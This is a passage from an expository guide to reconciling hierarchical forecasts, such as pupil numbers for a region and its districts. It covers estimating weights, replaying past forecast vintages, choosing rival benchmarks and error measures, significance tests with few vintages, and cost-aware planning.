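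Estimating these coefficients adds variance. In the simplest hierarchy, each district now needs three coefficients instead of one, and with ten years of records the added variance rises from about an eighth of the minimum variance to about half. In the simulated hierarchy of 43 series, with all correlations non-negative and 100 past observations, the estimated MinT-U reduced squared error on the data used for fitting by 88%. On new data, it made the forecasts 9% worse than the unadjusted ones, while MinT with shrinkage made them 17% better than the unadjusted ones. MinT-U needed 300 or more observations to do better.

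Nguyen and colleagues make the idea more practical by fitting the regressions with a ridge penalty, which pulls all the coefficients towards zero. They prove that the forecasts still add up as long as every series uses the same predictors and the same penalty. They tested this on monthly Australian tourism data with 112 series and at least 120 months of history. With ARIMA base forecasts, their best variant cut the squared error of the national forecast by 6.3% over horizons of up to a year, whereas the standard methods hardly improved it. Below the national level it cut the error by more than 10%. They chose that variant from several after seeing the results, so a new user would probably see a somewhat smaller gain. A planner with ten annual records cannot use this method, because that is too few to set the penalty, let alone estimate the coefficients.

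### When a total from different data helps

A forecast of the total can avoid most of these limits if its errors have different causes from those of the series-level forecasts. Its accuracy alone does not determine the gain. Li, Hu and Kang derive the gain from adding one more forecast to an existing set. Their formula first removes whatever the existing errors already explain, and an extra forecast helps only if it carries information about what remains uncertain.

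A regional total could come from an algorithm much like the districts' or from a rougher demographic method. The algorithm's error is the sum of the two district errors plus a little noise of its own, for a variance of 1,250. The demographic method's error is independent of the district errors and has a variance of 2,400. Reconciling with the algorithm's total does not improve the forecast for district A, because the gap between that total and the sum of the district forecasts consists only of the extra noise. Reconciling with the demographic total cuts A's error variance from 900 to 675, even though that total has almost twice the error variance of the algorithm's.

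To test the effect of outside information, Nguyen and colleagues added advance information about the hidden factor to the simulated forecast of one of the two parts, much as a finance ministry can use its own spending plans to forecast government expenditure. The other two forecasts still used only the past values of their own series. MinT with the true weights reduced the summed squared error from 7.776 to 4.343, or 44%, compared with less than 0.4% without that information. Equal weights reduced it by only 3.4%, so the outside information was of little use without good weights.

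In that experiment the informed forecast was for a part, but a planner's extra information is usually about the total. The gain formula covers that case too. If the forecast of the total accounted for the hidden factor, its error variance would be 2, all of it unforeseeable noise. Reconciliation would reduce the error variance of each part from 1.8 to 1.04, where the lowest possible value is 1. The forecast of the total would not improve, but the forecasts of the parts would get 95% of the possible improvement.

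The demographers' pupil forecast is close to this case for the 45 pupils of the gap that come from births and school rolls, but not for the 15 that come from migration, where both sources may be wrong in the same way. A forecast of next year's deaths is less promising. Demographers know how many people are reaching old age, but the population ages slowly, so an algorithm that follows recent deaths will already capture most of that trend. Neither can predict a severe influenza winter, which would raise deaths in the region and its districts alike.

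A total forecast from different data can also substantially improve the 100 small series if their errors are correlated, as in the earlier example of 50 districts that shared one model. If every pair has a correlation of 0.3 and the total's error is still independent of theirs, reconciliation reduces each series' error variance by 30% instead of 0.75%. It reduces the total's error variance by 1% instead of 25%.

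## How to test whether reconciliation helped

The gain formula shows what reconciliation achieves when the error variances are correct. A planner only has estimates of them, so the reliable check is to repeat the whole process as of past dates and compare the results with what happened.

### Replaying past forecasts

1. List the past demographic vintages, with the date on which a planner could first have used each one.
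2. For each vintage, make the algorithm's rolling-origin forecasts from the same date and for the same years.
3. Estimate the weights only from errors that a planner already knew on that date.
4. Reconcile the forecasts, and make rival forecasts from the same inputs.
5. Compare all the forecasts with the final counts, separately for each level and each horizon.

The most common mistake is to let later information into the test. Statistical offices revise population estimates after a census, and late registrations add to the count of births. Running the demographers' model for 2019 on today's version of the data gives a forecast that nobody could have made then, and it will usually look too accurate. The planner therefore needs the figures the office published at the time. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) tests machine learning against the Phillips curve (a standard economic relation between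 inflation and unemployment) and compares each model's errors on the data available at the time with its errors on revised data. A planner who has both versions of a demographic forecast can make the same comparison.

Few vintages remain after step 3 at long horizons. By the end of 2026, annual vintages from 2016 to 2025 give ten errors one year ahead but only six errors five years ahead. A planner could have known only one of those six when the 2021 vintage came out. For five-year-ahead forecasts, the planner therefore has to set the weights in advance, for example from published error studies, and test those weights.

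Weights estimated from an algorithm's in-sample residuals are a poor substitute for weights estimated from held-out errors. *Balancing Accuracy and Costs in Cross-Temporal Hierarchies* (Abolghasemi, Girolimetto and Di Fonzo, 2024) reports tests on gradient-boosting forecasts of wind power, reconciled across time scales from ten minutes to eight hours. The best method's squared error was 17.5% below a naive benchmark's when the weights came from 92 days of held-out errors, but 10.7% below it when they came from in-sample residuals. Structural scaling, which needs no record of errors, had a squared error 16.3% below the benchmark's and was more accurate than every method that used in-sample residuals.

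### Four rivals

Comparing reconciled forecasts only with the unadjusted ones can make almost any method look good. In the pupil example, MinT gives 1,020 for the region, 590 for A and 430 for B. The planner should score it against four rivals:

| Rival | Region, A, B | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1,000, 620, 440 | Whether making the forecasts add up costs accuracy |
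| Bottom-up | 1,060, 620, 440 | Whether the demographic total adds anything |
| Top-down with forecast shares | 1,000, 585, 415 | Whether the district forecasts should change the total |
| Plain average of bottom-up and top-down | 1,030, 602, 428 | Whether estimated weights beat equal ones |

The demographers don't forecast individual districts, so the plain average uses their total, split among the districts by forecast shares. If MinT is no more accurate than this average, the benefit came from pooling two sources, and the planner can drop the covariance matrix.

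### Levels, horizons and scale

*On the evaluation of hierarchical forecasts* (Athanasopoulos and Kourentzes, 2023) lists what a fair test has to consider: the scale of the series, series with many zeros, the forecast horizon, the use of several test periods, and the different decisions the forecasts serve.

A single score for the whole hierarchy hides differences between levels and horizons. Li and colleagues calculate the typical error for each level at each forecast date, then average over the dates. They pool the horizons, but a planner should also score each horizon separately, because the best method can change with the horizon. In the Australian labour-market test by Girolimetto and colleagues, MinT with shrinkage was best one month ahead. It cut the error of the unemployment rates for the larger groups by 5.5%, compared with 3.3% for variance-only weights. At 24 months, variance-only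 weights were best at every level.

When errors are measured in pupils, the largest series dominate the average. One remedy is to divide each series' squared error by that of its unadjusted forecast and take the geometric mean of the ratios. If the squared error doubles in one district and halves in another, the geometric mean is 1, which correctly shows no overall change, while the ordinary mean is 1.25. The planner should also score duplicated series, such as a district and its only school, only once. *Forecast combination based forecast reconciliation* makes this point for unbalanced hierarchies.

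### Why squared error suits forecasts that add up

The best point forecast depends on how the planner scores it. The mean of the possible outcomes minimises expected squared error, and the means of the individual series always sum to the mean of the total. The median minimises expected absolute error, but medians usually don't add up this way when outcomes are skewed.

Suppose each of two hamlets will have no new pupils with probability 0.6 or five with probability 0.4, independently. Each hamlet's mean is 2, and the total's mean is 4. Each hamlet's median is 0, but the total's median is 5, because the total is 0 with probability 0.36, 5 with probability 0.48 and 10 with probability 0.16. Forecasting the medians gives the smallest possible expected absolute errors, 2 pupils for each hamlet and 2.6 for the total, but the medians do not add up. The means add up, but their expected absolute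 errors are larger, 2.4 for each hamlet and about 2.9 for the total. A planner who scored absolute errors would conclude that making the forecasts add up had reduced accuracy.

Kolassa's commentary *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) works through a smoother case, in which two series each have a mean of 2 and a long upper tail. (MAE is mean absolute error and MAPE is mean absolute percentage error.) The table shows the best forecast under each measure, and how the best forecast of the total depends on the correlation between the series.

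| Measure | Each series | Sum of the two | Total, independent | Total, correlation 0.78 | Total, correlation −0.66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Absolute error | 1.68 | 3.36 | 3.67 | 3.42 | 3.83 |
| Percentage error | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.67 | 1.67 | 3.56 |

A miss of a given size produces a larger percentage error when the outcome is small, so this measure favors forecasts well below the mean. For independent series, the best forecast of the total under this measure is almost twice the sum of the best forecasts of the parts. Kolassa concludes that squared error, weighted if necessary, is the right measure for forecasts that must add up, and that absolute error is acceptable only when outcomes are symmetric. Outcomes in villages with a few births a year are not symmetric enough, but those in districts with hundreds of pupils probably are.

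The ends of the series' forecast ranges don't add up to the ends of the total's range, and the difference can be large. Hu and Kang (2026), in *Coherence is not enough*, forecast Australian tourism one quarter ahead at 28 past dates. They compared the sum of the regions' 95th percentiles with the 95th percentile of the national total under bottom-up forecasting. The median difference was 160% of the width of the national 90% range. A planner should therefore score each series' range separately instead of checking whether the ends add up.

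### What a significance test can show

Suppose that five past vintages give the following errors for district A, where MinT takes off half the gap each time:

| Vintage | Gap | A's error, unadjusted | A's error, reconciled | Fall in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 45 | 30 | 1,125 |
| 2 | −60 | −20 | 10 | 300 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 25 | 275 |
| 4 | 40 | −10 | −30 | −800 |
| 5 | 60 | 35 | 5 | 1,200 |

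The average squared error falls from 930 to 510, or 45%. The standard test for comparing two forecasts, which Diebold and Mariano published in 1995, divides the average of the last column by its standard error. Here the ratio is 420/363, or 1.16, below the 2.78 needed for significance at the usual 5% level with five values. If the average and the spread stayed the same, the planner would need 17 independent vintages to reach significance, which would take more than 30 years from an office that publishes every second year.

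Other tests have the same limit. *Automobile demand forecasting* uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and compares the ranks of gains and losses. With five vintages, even five gains out of five give a two-sided p-value of 2/32, or 6.25%, so the result can't be significant at the 5% level.

Overlapping forecasts make matters worse. Five-year forecasts from 2015 and 2016 share four years, so a migration shock in 2018 affects both errors, and the two vintages count for little more than one. The Diebold–Mariano test allows for this by including the correlation between differences up to $h-1$ dates apart, where $h$ is the horizon. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed a further correction for small samples in 1997, which *Forecasting in the Fog* applies even with more than 200 observations. It multiplies the test statistic by

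$$
\sqrt{\frac{N+1-2h+h(h-1)/N}{N}},
$$

where $N$ is the number of forecast dates. With ten annual vintages and a five-year horizon, the factor is 0.55. With five vintages it is zero, so no improvement, however large, could be significant.

Without a suitable correction, the test too often finds differences that don't exist. *ForeComp* (2026) simulated pairs of equally accurate forecasts. With 75 dates and a horizon of 12 steps, two standard versions of the test found a difference 15.5% and 11.6% of the time instead of 5%. Versions with wider critical values, which allow for uncertainty in the standard error, stayed near 5%. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022) has only 36 to 42 forecasts per horizon and repeats its tests with several versions, which is sensible when records are short.

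Adding districts does not solve this, because they share the same few errors in the demographic total and often the same shocks. Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues (2020), in *Equal Predictive Ability Tests for Panel Data*, developed tests for many related series that allow for such dependence. These tests can compare accuracy on average or within groups of series, such as towns and villages, but they still need enough dates to measure how the results vary over time.

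A planner with five vintages should therefore show the difference for every date and treat any test as descriptive. Hu and Kang do this even with 28 dates. They resample blocks of four consecutive quarters, to keep related dates together, and call the resulting interval descriptive. The planner can also check the result against the gain formula. With the variances assumed for the pupil example, the formula predicts a 50% cut in A's squared error, and the cut across the five vintages is 45%. If the variances came from evidence other than these vintages, that agreement supports reconciliation better than a test on five numbers can.

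### Signs of failure

**One level improves while another gets worse.** Aikawa and colleagues saw this in one of their tests. MinT involves no such trade-off when $W$ is right and the forecasts are unbiased, so the pattern points to a wrong $W$ or biased forecasts. The planner should first correct any bias and try variance-only weights. If one level still gets worse, the planner can hold fixed the forecasts that got worse, or give each level its own weight in the adjustment. *Automobile demand forecasting* takes the second approach. It tries eleven weights for the bottom level, from 0 to 1, and keeps the one with the smallest bottom-level error on three years of data before the test period.

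If the gap between the demographic total and the sum of the series forecasts keeps the same sign, that suggests one source is biased. If neither were, positive and negative gaps should be about equally common, and five independent gaps would all have the same sign only one time in 16. The planner should first check that past series outcomes add up to the past totals, then find out which source is biased. If the algorithm is biased because it extends past growth while births are falling, giving it the births data is safer than subtracting its average past error, because that error will change when births start to rise.

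The weights can swing between dates, so the planner should record each forecast's share of the gap at every past date. If the region's share varies between 20% and 50%, the same 60-pupil gap puts the regional forecast anywhere from 1,012 to 1,030. The planner can steady the weights by using stronger shrinkage, estimating only variances or fixing the weights in advance. *Iterative Trace Minimization for the Reconciliation of Very Short Hierarchical Time Series* recommends choosing the method by cross-validation when the series are long enough. The planner must then score the chosen method on later dates not used to choose it.

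A few series can account for much of the average gain, as a handful of extreme census tracts did when forecasts in the United States were adjusted to match totals. The planner should report how many series improved and the median change, then recalculate the average gain without the few series that improved most. If the gain disappears, it makes sense to adjust only the volatile series.

### Accuracy, agreement and the cost of decisions

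Forecasts that agree can be useful even when they are no more accurate. If reconciliation leaves every typical error unchanged, it still prevents the districts from preparing 1,060 places while the region pays for 1,000 pupils. If it raises the typical error of the regional forecast from 24 pupils to 25, the planner can weigh that increase against the problems caused by two plans that differ by 60. Accuracy scores do not include this benefit, so a reviewer should judge it separately.

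Nor does agreement make a set of numbers a good plan. Hu and Kang describe two shops with average demand of 40 and 60 units and a fixed total stock of 85. Demand in the first shop is more variable, and running out there costs nine times as much per unit as having stock left over. In the second shop, it costs 1.5 times as much. All of these allocations add up to 85:

| Allocation | Shop 1 | Shop 2 | Expected cost |
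|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation weighted by variance | 28.0 | 57.0 | 144 |
| Reconciliation with equal weights | 32.5 | 52.5 | 123 |
| Half each | 42.5 | 42.5 | 97 |
| Lowest expected cost | 51.1 | 33.9 | 91 |

Weighting by variance cuts the forecast most for the shop with the least predictable demand, where running out also costs most. A reconciled forecast estimates demand, and how much to stock is a separate decision.

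The same issue arises in planning schools. Suppose a missing place costs four times as much as an empty one. The cheapest plan for each district is then the 80th percentile of its forecast, which with the MinT ranges is 608 places in A and 443 in B, or 1,051 in total. Rooms cannot move between districts, so the districts need all 1,051. Teachers who can move between districts could be planned for the region as a whole, using its 80th percentile of 1,037. The two totals should differ from each other and from the forecast of 1,020 pupils.

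Scoring forecasts by the cost of their errors instead of by squared error can reverse their ranking. In Hu and Kang's tourism test, the mean forecasts had lower squared error than the 80th percentile forecasts at 19 of the 28 dates. But when under-forecasting cost four times as much as over-forecasting, the 80th percentile forecasts had the lower cost at all 28.

*Value-oriented forecast reconciliation for renewables in electricity markets* (Wen and Pinson, 2025) compares two reconciliation models for a manager who sells the combined output of four wind farms in advance and pays for any difference between the amount offered and the amount produced. One model was trained to minimise squared error, and the other to raise every farm's profit above what it would earn alone. In simulations with fixed prices, the profit-trained model's typical error was about 10 to 15% larger in most settings,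 but it generally earned more. When the farms supplied the 75th percentile of their forecasts, the most profitable offer at those prices, instead of the mean, the accuracy-trained model usually earned them less than selling alone without reconciliation.

With two years of Danish prices, the four farms earned a combined €100.6 an hour when each sold alone. When they sold together, they earned €101.2 with bottom-up forecasts, €101.3 with the accuracy-trained model and €101.9 with the profit-trained one. The accuracy-trained model raised earnings by only €0.1 an hour over bottom-up, so most of its gain came from selling together. Even with the profit-trained model, the farms earned only 1.3% more than they did selling alone.

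Abolghasemi and colleagues also scored their wind forecasts by the consequences of errors, separating shortfalls, which bring fines, from surpluses, which lose revenue. Reconciling across all ten time scales was the most accurate and lost less revenue, but using only the four scales up to an hour balanced fines and lost revenue better. Their measures use the relative size of the misses and no prices, so they show which way a method errs but not what the errors cost. A school planner would have to set a cost for an empty place and for a missing one before using this kind of score.

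### A reviewer's checklist

- Did each test use the demographic vintage, district data and weights available on that date?
- Do past outcomes add up, and do the gaps change sign?
- Is reconciliation more accurate than bottom-up, top-down and a plain average, as well as the unadjusted forecasts?
- Are the results separate for each level and horizon, with no series counted twice?
- Is the measure squared error, or are the outcomes symmetric enough for absolute error?
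- How many independent forecast dates are there, after allowing for overlap?
- How stable are the weights from one date to the next?
- Does the gain survive without the few series that improved most?
- Did anyone choose the method after seeing the test results?
- Which decisions will use the numbers, and what do errors in each direction cost?
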